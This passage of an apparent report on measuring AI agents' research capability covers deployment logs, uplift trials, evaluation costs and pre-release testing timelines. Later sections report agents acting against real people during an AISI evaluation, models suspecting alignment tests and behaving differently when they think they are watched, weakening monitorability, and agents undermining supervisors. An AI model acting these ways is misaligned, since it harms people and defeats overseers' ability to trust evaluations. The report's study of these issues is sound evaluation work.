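The agent improves on both kinds of task, but its overall success rate falls by six points. Sorting tasks by length doesn't prevent this, because routine and difficult three-hour tasks are in the same group.

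The success rate can also rise while the agents stay the same, because people learn what agents are good at and stop giving them hopeless tasks. The Rundown AI notes that both better models and better choices about what to delegate could explain OpenAI's results. The doubling from 23% to 46% is therefore good evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but it doesn't show how much the agents improved.

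A company could separate the two effects by giving each new model the same set of old requests. It would have to save the state of the code at the time of each request, and someone would have to judge the new results. This would turn part of the log into a test suite of tasks that people actually wanted done.

### What never reaches the log

Logs contain only the tasks people chose to delegate. In OpenAI's September data, very little of what agents produced was high-level planning. This could mean that agents plan badly, that researchers don't trust them to plan, or that researchers enjoy doing it themselves. Success rates on the delegated tasks can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

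This matters more for week-long tasks, because people have more to lose by delegating them. Suppose a company has 500 week-long tasks and delegates the 100 that look most suitable, and agents finish 30 of them. If agents would have finished only 2% of the other 400, their success rate across all 500 would be 7.6%, about a quarter of the 30% in the log. An evaluator could measure this difference by asking staff to delegate a few randomly chosen tasks, but a manager might reasonably object to handing over a week of work that is likely to fail.

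Many results also go unchecked. A researcher may accept an analysis and discover months later that it was wrong, after the classifier has recorded a success. The experiment described earlier, in which GPT-6 Astra mistook the result of its own faulty setting for a finding about other models, would probably have counted as a success if nobody had examined the data.

Excluding sessions with uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI did in September, avoids guessing, but the success rate among the remaining sessions may differ from the rate across all of them. For example, if 300 of 1,000 sessions have no clear outcome and agents succeed in 46% of the other 700, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The range is probably wider for long tasks, because it takes longer to find out whether they succeeded. Companies could help readers by reporting how many sessions they excluded at each task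 length.

Despite these problems, a log can show that something is possible. One well-documented log of an agent finishing a week-long project alone is as informative as the same result in an open-world evaluation. Logs can also reveal kinds of failure that a test designer would not have thought to test for.

### Who can check the results

Log studies are cheap for anyone who has the data. If each of METR's 5,305 transcripts contained 100,000 tokens, a model priced at $1 per million tokens could read them all for about $530. Most of the expense is in having experts check the model's judgments. At $275 an hour and two hours per task, checking 300 week-long tasks would cost $165,000, about 6% of the $2.64 million needed to build and time the suite of 30 tasks in the earlier example. If the 300 tasks were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, compared with 15 for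 the suite.

Few outsiders can study these records, because the AI companies hold them. A company decides which sessions to include, how to define success and which charts to publish, and it can change its method between reports, as OpenAI did in November. It also has a commercial interest in how capable its agents appear. Naam praises OpenAI for publishing detailed data and Google for starting to, and criticizes Anthropic for releasing less. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to report publicly on their progress toward AI that improves AI.

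Publishing more totals would help only a little, because nobody can use a percentage to check how a particular session was classified. An outside evaluator would need to draw its own random sample of sessions, including the ones the company excluded, and read the original transcripts inside the company's systems. It could then publish the classifier's error rates without revealing what any researcher was working on. The evaluator would also need someone who understands the company's research well enough to tell whether the agent's work was right, and most such people work for the company.

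## Trials that measure how much agents help people

An uplift trial measures how much an agent helps by randomly assigning tools to people or tasks, then comparing how long the work took or how good it was. Because the assignment is random, neither group should have better people or easier tasks, except by luck. A log can show that a researcher finished a job with an agent, but not how long the job would have taken without one, so METR's study of its own transcripts had to rely on an AI model's estimate.

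Uplift, or how much an agent helps people, differs from how often it succeeds alone. Suppose an agent finishes half of all 40-hour tasks alone, and a person needs 8 hours to check each result and redoes the failures from scratch. The average task then takes the person 8 + 0.5 × 40 = 28 hours, a speed-up of 1.4 times. If checking took 20 hours, the agent would save no time. Another agent might reliably do 30 of the 40 hours' work but never finish a task, so it would score zero on a pass/fail test. If checking its work took 4 hours, the person would need 14 hours to check and finish each task, a speed-up of 2.9 times.

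People can also benefit from agents without saving time. Someone who finishes the code early may spend the spare hours on better tests and documentation, and a trial that records only hours would show no gain. Agents make it worthwhile to do some work that nobody would otherwise have attempted, and a trial that starts from a list of planned tasks leaves this work out.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

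*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the best-known uplift trial, found that AI made developers slower. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models.

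Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The experiment assigned the tools by task instead of by person, so every developer worked both with and without AI, and a few unusually fast people could not have produced the result. It was a hard test for the AI tools because these developers already knew their code very well and needed little help finding their way around it.

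The finding applies to tools from February to June 2025 and no longer shows how agents affect developers' work. METR's more recent data suggest that newer models speed developers up, but METR could not measure by how much.

### Why METR had to redesign the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who had a median of ten years' experience. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part in a study that would make them do half their work without AI.

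When METR (2026) surveyed the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Leaving out a single task that AI speeds up greatly can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine 4-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to 2 hours. The ten tasks take 56 hours without AI and about 36 with it, a saving of 35%. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks to the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

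The raw results were in the direction METR expected, but no effect was still within the margin of error:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned for the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR believes the second trial probably understates the speed-up. Besides holding back tasks, some people were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI, though METR thinks their higher expectations of AI mattered more.

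Tasks had also become harder to time. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and some found it difficult to report how long each task had taken. This would be a much bigger problem for a week-long task, during which an agent might run for many hours at a time.

A separate bias could make AI look more useful than it is. The LessWrong post *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who now rely on AI have become slower without it, so a task that took 8 hours in 2024 might now take them 20 hours unaided. Measured against 20 hours instead of 8, an agent's speed-up would be 2.5 times as large. The longer time is the right comparison for a company that wants to know what it would lose without its agents, but it would overstate how much AI has added since 2024. The same slowdown would lengthen any new human baselines and so inflate agents' time horizons.

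METR listed several alternatives, including shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that everyone attempts, and assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last option stops people from picking which tasks to submit, but it makes taking part even less attractive to someone who likes working with AI. It also needs more participants, because it can't compare each developer's work with AI to their own work without it.

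### How new kinds of work change the answer

Even a trial that everyone joined would have to account for people doing different work once they have an agent. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) distinguishes three measures. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do their present work than they would have without AI. Uplift in value is how much more their output is worth for the same hours. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR paper differentiates AI productivity uplift across old, new, and value-based tasks*, uplift in value should fall between the other two, with uplift on old tasks the lowest.

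Uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks can differ widely. For example, a researcher might work 40 hours a week, half of them on code, and use an agent that makes coding ten times as fast without changing anything else. The old week's work now takes 22 hours (2 of coding and 20 of other work), so uplift on old tasks is about 1.8 times. But the researcher may keep coding for 20 hours a week because coding is now so much faster. Without AI, the new week's output would have taken 220 hours (200 of coding and 20 of other work) instead of 40, so uplift on new tasks is 5.5 times.

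Neither figure shows how much more the week's output is worth. Much of the extra code may be of little use while the researcher still has only 20 hours for everything else. A July note from METR (2026) gives a formula for the uplift in value when people divide their time in the best way:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the uplift in value, β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra code can make up for less of everything else. At σ = 0, code and everything else are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes U = g^β, and people divide their time as they did before AI.

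For the researcher in the example (β = 0.5, g = 10), the three measures are:

| σ | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 9.2 |

A defensible estimate of how much the agent helps could therefore be anywhere from 1.8 to 9.2 times. METR tests a range of values for σ because nobody knows the right one for AI research.

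The note applies this reasoning to Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. It argues that coding agents plausibly give individual researchers more than a twofold uplift. If researchers spend half their time on code and σ is close to 1, eight times as much code would mean an uplift in value of 8^0.5, or 2.8 times, which is about a third of what the amount of code would suggest.

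METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked them directly how AI tools had changed the value of their work, as they, their team or their managers would judge it. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR doubts that the gains are this large, and it had found in its first developer trial that people's estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable.

The three measures also help explain why the studies' results differ. METR's transcript study, with ratios of 1.5 to 13, measured something close to uplift on new tasks, because it started from work staff had already done with the agent. In both developer trials, people named their tasks before the random draw, which kept the work the same in both groups. But in the second trial, some developers had already begun to choose tasks that suited agents.

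### Comparing two models on one task

METR's next design gave every participant the same task and an agent. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. The task was to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training) run as fast as possible. Participants had eight hours of active working time, which didn't include time when only their agents were running.

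People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This design removes the main reason people had for refusing to take part, because nobody has to give up AI. It also avoids a comparison group that is out of practice at working alone. Participants can't choose which tasks to submit, and the fixed goal prevents them from spending the time they save on different work. An evaluator could also hide the name of the model from participants, although people who use both models every day might recognize them. This kind of concealment isn't possible when one group works without AI, because participants know whether they have a model.

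However, the pilot does not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as they would be alone, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast on this task. If Opus 4.6 instead made them take a fifth longer, as early-2025 tools did with METR's developers, Fable 5 would make them about 1.5 times as fast.

An evaluator could build a longer record by comparing each new model with the one before and multiplying the results, but the error would grow with each comparison. If each comparison were accurate to within a factor of 1.5 and the errors were independent, a chain of four would be accurate only to within a factor of 2.25. This method also requires companies to keep old models available and participants to be willing to use them.

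A ratio like 1.8 depends on the level of improvement at which the evaluator compares the groups' times. Progress on a speed problem usually slows as the easy improvements run out. In a hypothetical case, people with the older model might cut a script's running time by 58% in five hours and by 60% in eight, while people with the newer model reach 58% in four hours and 60% in 4.4. The newer model's speed-up would be 1.25 at the 58% mark but 1.8 at the 60% mark. Publishing both groups' progress over the full eight hours would let readers see how much the ratio varies.

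METR presents the work as a pilot, in a series of notes that receive less review than its main research. The pilot used one task with an unusually clear measure of success, which is the kind of work agents do best. A better model might save less time on a project where people have to decide what to measure, or it might save more if the older model was of no use there. Gains on a fixed task also may not carry over to everyday work. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) describes an observational study of developers who lost access to Fable 5 for two and a half weeks and mostly went back to Opus 4.8. They merged almost as much work as before.

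### Two months in a biology laboratory

The pilot lasted one working day per person. The best example of what a much longer trial involves comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners learn laboratory skills that someone could misuse. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet.

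Each participant worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025, a total of 156 hours, or about four working weeks. Using harmless substitutes, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

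The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so there was no meaningful difference. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though this difference was not quite statistically significant. They also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An analysis they added later, which pooled the tasks, estimated the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

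Measuring progress by stage was again more informative than measuring only final results. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the group without AI. This suggests that the models helped people start the tasks and make progress, even if they didn't help them finish. Participants with AI had trouble getting correct genetic sequences and lists of materials from the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

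Unlike METR's developers, the participants without AI accepted the restriction. In each group, 64 people attended at least 35 sessions, and only four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI. The study supplied the devices and blocked AI tools on its network. The work was also new to the participants, so they weren't giving up a faster way of doing it. A comparison without AI may therefore remain possible for beginners after it stops being practical for professionals.

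The available models changed during the trial and again before its results were published. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in the seventh week and to Anthropic's Opus 4.1 in the last week. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Opus 4.6 was available. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from the best models, partly because newer tools are better at the sequence work that caused so much trouble in the trial.

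Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $25 an hour, their time would cost $566,000, not counting the laboratory, materials, staff or the bonus for completing the study. METR's original set of human baselines took about a ninth as many hours.

### What a week-long trial would cost

The number of participants depends mostly on how much people's speeds vary and how small an effect the evaluator wants to detect. For two equal groups, a standard approximation is:

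people in each group = 2 × (2.8 × s / ln r)²

Here r is the true speed-up, and s is the spread of people's times, measured as the standard deviation of the times' natural logarithms. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at 95% confidence. In METR's baselines, 80% of single successful attempts fell within a factor of 2.7 of a task's true length, which implies that s is about 0.78. The table assumes that everyone works for 40 hours at $150 an hour, the rate METR paid in its first developer trial.

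| True speed-up | People needed, both groups | Hours of work | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 568 | 22,720 | $3.4 million |
| 1.5 times | 116 | 4,640 | $696,000 |
| 1.8 times | 56 | 2,240 | $336,000 |
| 3 times | 16 | 640 | $96,000 |

If the speed-up were as large as the pilot's, pay for the week-long trial would be about an eighth of the $2.64 million needed to build and time the suite of 30 week-long tasks in the earlier example. An eight-hour version of the trial would cost $67,000. If each person ran one agent throughout, computing would add $13,000 to $40,000 to the week-long trial, at the hourly prices of the MirrorCode runs described earlier.

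Using fewer people would save money but make the result too imprecise to be useful. With ten people in each group, a measured speed-up of 1.8 would have a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 3.6, which is consistent with the newer model being anything from slightly worse to more than three times as fast.

Testing each later model would take another 28 people and cost $168,000, because nobody can do the same task twice. This assumes the evaluator can reuse the older group's results. If people have become better at working with agents in the meantime, their experience will make the new model look more helpful than it is. The suite costs $54,000 per additional model, so a trial is cheaper only for comparing a few models.

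Having each person do two tasks, one with each model, would reduce the cost, because the evaluator could compare each person's times with their own. METR got the same advantage in its developer trials by assigning AI use by task rather than by person. If a person's own times vary only half as much as times vary between people, about ten participants would be enough to detect a 1.8-fold speed-up. They would each work for two weeks, or 800 hours in total, for $120,000. The evaluator would need two comparable week-long tasks and would have to vary which model people used for each task.

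A cheaper proposal needs no comparison group. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, suggests estimating how long a task would have taken an engineer in 2022 and measuring only how long it takes someone with the latest agent. For example, the post estimates that a basic JavaScript interpreter would take 80 hours to write without AI. If 50 such tasks took an hour each with an agent, testing a new model would cost about $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a valuable field.

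The savings come from replacing the most expensive measurement with an estimate. METR's expert estimates were typically within a factor of about four of a task's true length, and averaging over 50 tasks would reduce the random part of that error to a factor of about 1.3. Averaging would not reduce a consistent bias, but the bias would cancel out when an evaluator compares two models, as it does with time horizons.

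## Whether testing can keep up with new models

Most of these methods take months to prepare, and agents improve in the meantime. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR estimated in November, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or 3.2, in six months. An evaluator who spends six months building a suite for agents with a 40-hour horizon will finish it when the best agents have a horizon of about 127 hours.

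### How far ahead to build

The suite also has to stay useful for a while after it is ready. The task length to plan for is:

L = h × 2^((b + u)/d)

Here h is today's horizon, b is the time it takes to build the suite, u is how long the evaluator wants to use it, and d is the doubling time, with b, u and d in months. The table assumes a 40-hour horizon, six months of building and six months of use. The doubling times are METR's central estimate and the two ends of its 95% interval.

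| Doubling time | Horizon when the suite is ready | Horizon after six months of use | Time until horizons reach 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 290 hours | 2,100 hours | 5 months |
| 3.6 months | 127 hours | 400 hours | 8 months |
| 4.9 months | 93 hours | 220 hours | 11 months |

METR's longest tasks take about 200 hours, and its naive extrapolation of the trend has horizons reaching that length in July 2027. The suite will probably stop giving reliable estimates before then, as the January suite did at about half the length of its longest task. At that proportion, measuring a 400-hour horizon would require tasks of 800 hours, or 20 working weeks.

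Someone working 40 hours a week does about 626 hours of work in 3.6 months, the doubling time for horizons. Once horizons reach 626 hours, which happens in early 2028 on the central trend, they will double before anyone can finish a single timed attempt at a task that long. Evaluators would then have to rely on estimated times for the tasks that matter most.

If evaluators build a task that no current agent can finish, they have to pay a person to solve it or risk discovering a fault in it only when a capable agent arrives. Open-ended tasks, such as making a training script as fast as possible, go out of date more slowly because there is usually some improvement left to find, but their scores don't directly give a time horizon.

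Evaluators can also lose time to accidents. The UK's AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents with internet access acted against real people during an evaluation, an incident it reported in August. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most testing around October 1: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of runs, and a review of how it designs tests. At METR's estimated rate, time horizons grow by 21% during each month of a pause.

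### What fits before a release

Evaluators have even less time when they test a model before its release. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. An upper bound requires tasks that the model clearly cannot do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, so METR could not set a bound. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks ready to use.

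METR still had to reach a judgment, and it concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. Its results also looked roughly in line with the existing trend, and a little information from Anthropic supported this. METR's conclusion may well have been right, but it was inferred from the trend and a few observed weaknesses. METR didn't measure how often the model finishes such projects.

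By the time METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.1, it had come to rely mainly on information from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and ran a few of its own tests, including an open-ended research project, a set of conceptual arguments and a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR (2026) again had 10 business days of access for Claude Opus 5.5, and used five tasks.

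Ten business days is about two weeks, so the 19-day MirrorCode run would not have fitted, and a seven-day run would have left little time for a second attempt if the first failed. Many impressive runs are shorter. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in pre-release testing, the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. For runs of that length, staff time limits testing more than run time does. The suite of 30 week-long tasks in the earlier cost example needs 144 hours of expert review per model. If the runs took up the first week, four people would have to spend nearly all of the second week reviewing them, and METR's usual preparation would have to happen before the runs started.

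Relying on the company is reasonable when time is this short, since nobody could run 212 benchmarks and check the results in two weeks. But an outside evaluator can't easily check the company's scores or find out which results it left out. Anthropic also had the chance to review and edit METR's summaries of these evaluations, though METR wrote the first drafts, approved the final texts and did the work without pay.

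Testing earlier gives evaluators more time but may mean testing a different model from the one released. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, 47 days before the release, using a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on the speedrun and what Anthropic had told it. If Anthropic improved the model after that snapshot, the review would understate the released model's abilities.

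### Deciding without a clean measurement

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed this threshold because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress, and because the model was not close to replacing its research staff, especially more senior researchers.

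Neither reason depends on a time horizon. METR assessed the first by looking directly at Anthropic's progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. At the $275 an hour used in earlier examples, this would cost about $300,000, a tenth of the price of building the suite of week-long tasks and testing ten models on it.

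METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

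METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In that case, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, just below Anthropic's criterion. If the pace tripled, AI alone would have raised it to 2.6 times the old rate, well above the criterion. At METR's low figure of 1.3, the result would be about 1.2. METR's estimates therefore fall on both sides of the criterion, even after 11 weeks inside the company.

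Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and state whether they depended on the missing material. It acknowledges that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a greater loss, since other researchers might have interpreted the material differently.

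Outside reviews of a company's risk report can come out months after the date the report covers. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models the company had on July 15. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November, 113 days after July 15, which is slightly longer than METR's estimated doubling time. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

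On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis. A company that acts on expectations doesn't have to wait for a measurement that may arrive too late, but outsiders can check a test result more easily than an expectation.

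Some critics thought the observed evidence was already sufficient. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross it, and argues that such decisions depend on intuition about whether a higher score is high enough. This criticism has some merit, because a range of 1.3 to 3 can justify either answer unless the company has said in advance how certain it needs to be.

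Sometimes the missing evidence turns up after release. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the argument inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because by then there were test results and no public reports of the model automating a key field. Waiting for such evidence is sensible when a wrong decision would do little damage in the meantime, but evidence that arrives after release can't justify the original decision to release the model.

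### When an agent suspects a test

Extra time won't help if agents behave differently in tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. If that suspicion changes the model's behavior, evaluators can mispredict how it will behave in ordinary use, however many times they repeat the test.

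Suppose, using invented rates, that a model ignores a restriction in 10% of cases when it believes the situation is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%, or about 1.4%. In real use, if the model doesn't suspect a test, the rate will be 10%, about seven times as high.

Analyzing only the runs in which the model does not suspect a test is expensive, because an evaluator would need 2,500 runs to collect 100 of them. Under the assumptions of the earlier cost example, 2,500 week-long runs would cost $200,000 in computing and $550,000 in review. The 100 runs might also be a biased sample, since something unusual about them could have made the model less suspicious.

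The 96% figure does not show that the model's behavior changed, since a model can suspect a test and still act as it would otherwise. Anthropic also uses tools that examine the model's internal activity, and an AI judge decides whether awareness of a test influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such influence in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the influence was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe, so, as cheema points out, readers don't know how to adjust their confidence in the results.

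Test awareness is less of a problem for time horizons. An agent that finishes a week-long task has shown that it can, whether or not it believed it was being tested. A failure shows a lack of ability only if the agent was trying. Test awareness could therefore undermine an upper bound on an agent's ability more than a record of its successes, and METR was looking for an upper bound with Mythos 5.

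Longer tasks may make agents more likely to suspect a test, because the evaluator has to keep an invented project believable for thousands of steps. Deployment logs are a useful check, since most of the work in them is real, but interpreting them may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties of AI systems that help overseers notice when an agent does something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

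### More access, earlier warnings and longer waits

One remedy is to embed outside evaluators in the company all year, so that they don't have to start over with each model. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organizations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people working 1,800 hours a year at $275 an hour would cost about $3 million, roughly as much as running the suite of week-long tasks on ten models.

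Embedded evaluators can study models that the public never sees. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The objections are that redactions leave the public relying on the evaluators' word, and that people who spend years inside a company may come to share its assumptions. METR took no payment for its assessment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. This removes one source of pressure, but someone else has to fund the work.

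A cheaper option is to act on forecasts with a safety margin. Suppose a company needs six months to prepare new safeguards, which must be ready when its agents reach a 40-hour horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the company has to start when it reaches 12.6 hours. If the true horizon could be twice the measured one, the company should start when the measured horizon is 6.3 hours. If the measurement is accurate, it will have started 3.6 months early. If the true horizon is twice the measured one and doubles every 2.1 months, the safeguards will still be about two and a half months late.

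The margin has to be wide because good forecasters make large errors. Mowshowitz points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. A wide margin causes more false alarms, and companies under commercial pressure may stop responding to them.

Company records could give earlier warning than tests of finished models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of staff, what agents have permission to do, and how often agents undermine the people supervising them. Some of these figures would show what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets.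 Companies can report headcount and spending fairly easily. Rechecking old work for errors that reviewers missed takes the most effort, but it may be the most useful for week-long projects, where mistakes can stay hidden for a long time. Governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence and publish totals for the industry.

Chan and colleagues warn that no single measure is enough, and the dispute over Anthropic's code output shows why. Kwa wrote METR's July note on what an eightfold increase in code implies, but presents the conclusion as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with. One reader replied that AI lets their team try more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

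Two measures would give evaluators more time. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The table shows what an evaluator could do in each period. Every row except the last assumes that the tasks already exist.

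| Time available | Growth in horizons meanwhile | What an evaluator could finish |
|---|---|---|
| 10 business days | 9% | A handful of tasks, or one round of seven-day runs |
| 30 days | 21% | A 19-day run, with 11 days to review it |
| 60 days | 46% | A full suite of week-long tasks, with repairs and repeat runs |
| 90 days | 77% | An inside assessment as long as METR's 11 weeks |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | A new suite |

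Thirty days would be a clear improvement on ten business days, but "up to" 30 days can mean far fewer. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the voluntary arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration would not release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how much testing it involves.

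Amodei's proposal also covers companies' use of models in their own research, which can begin long before public release and which pre-release testing misses. The delay would be considerable. METR published its reviews of Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 at intervals of 84 and 69 days, so if each had counted as a much stronger model, a 90-day wait would have been longer than either interval. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain.

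### How urgent the lag is

Some people argue that companies should deploy new models more slowly because measurements of them are weak. A company can usually tolerate releasing a model three months later, but it may be unable to undo the harm from releasing one that was more capable than anyone realized. METR said that a more confident assessment of Mythos 5 would need more time, tests and information, which supports this argument. Mowshowitz goes further and raises the possibility of companies stopping altogether.

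Extra time alone doesn't produce a measurement. Another ten weeks with the same 38 tasks would still have left METR without an upper bound on Mythos 5. If regulators required such a bound before every release, they could block a harmless model indefinitely just because nobody had built hard enough tasks. A delay is easier to defend if evaluators have decided in advance which tests to run and which results would allow the release.

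Others find the lag less worrying because agents finish much shorter tasks in real use. The 50% horizon fitted earlier to OpenAI's October data was 2.2 hours and doubled about every five months. At that rate, it would reach 40 hours in mid-2028, which would give evaluators time to build three test suites in a row, at six months each. This is a fair reason not to treat every gain on METR's tests as an emergency, and anyone deciding which jobs to hand over to an agent can wait for better evidence.

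In its May review, METR criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. By November, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Yet researchers at OpenAI were still helping agents with many tasks that take a person less than a day. An evaluator who waited for agents to finish week-long projects alone would have missed this speedup.
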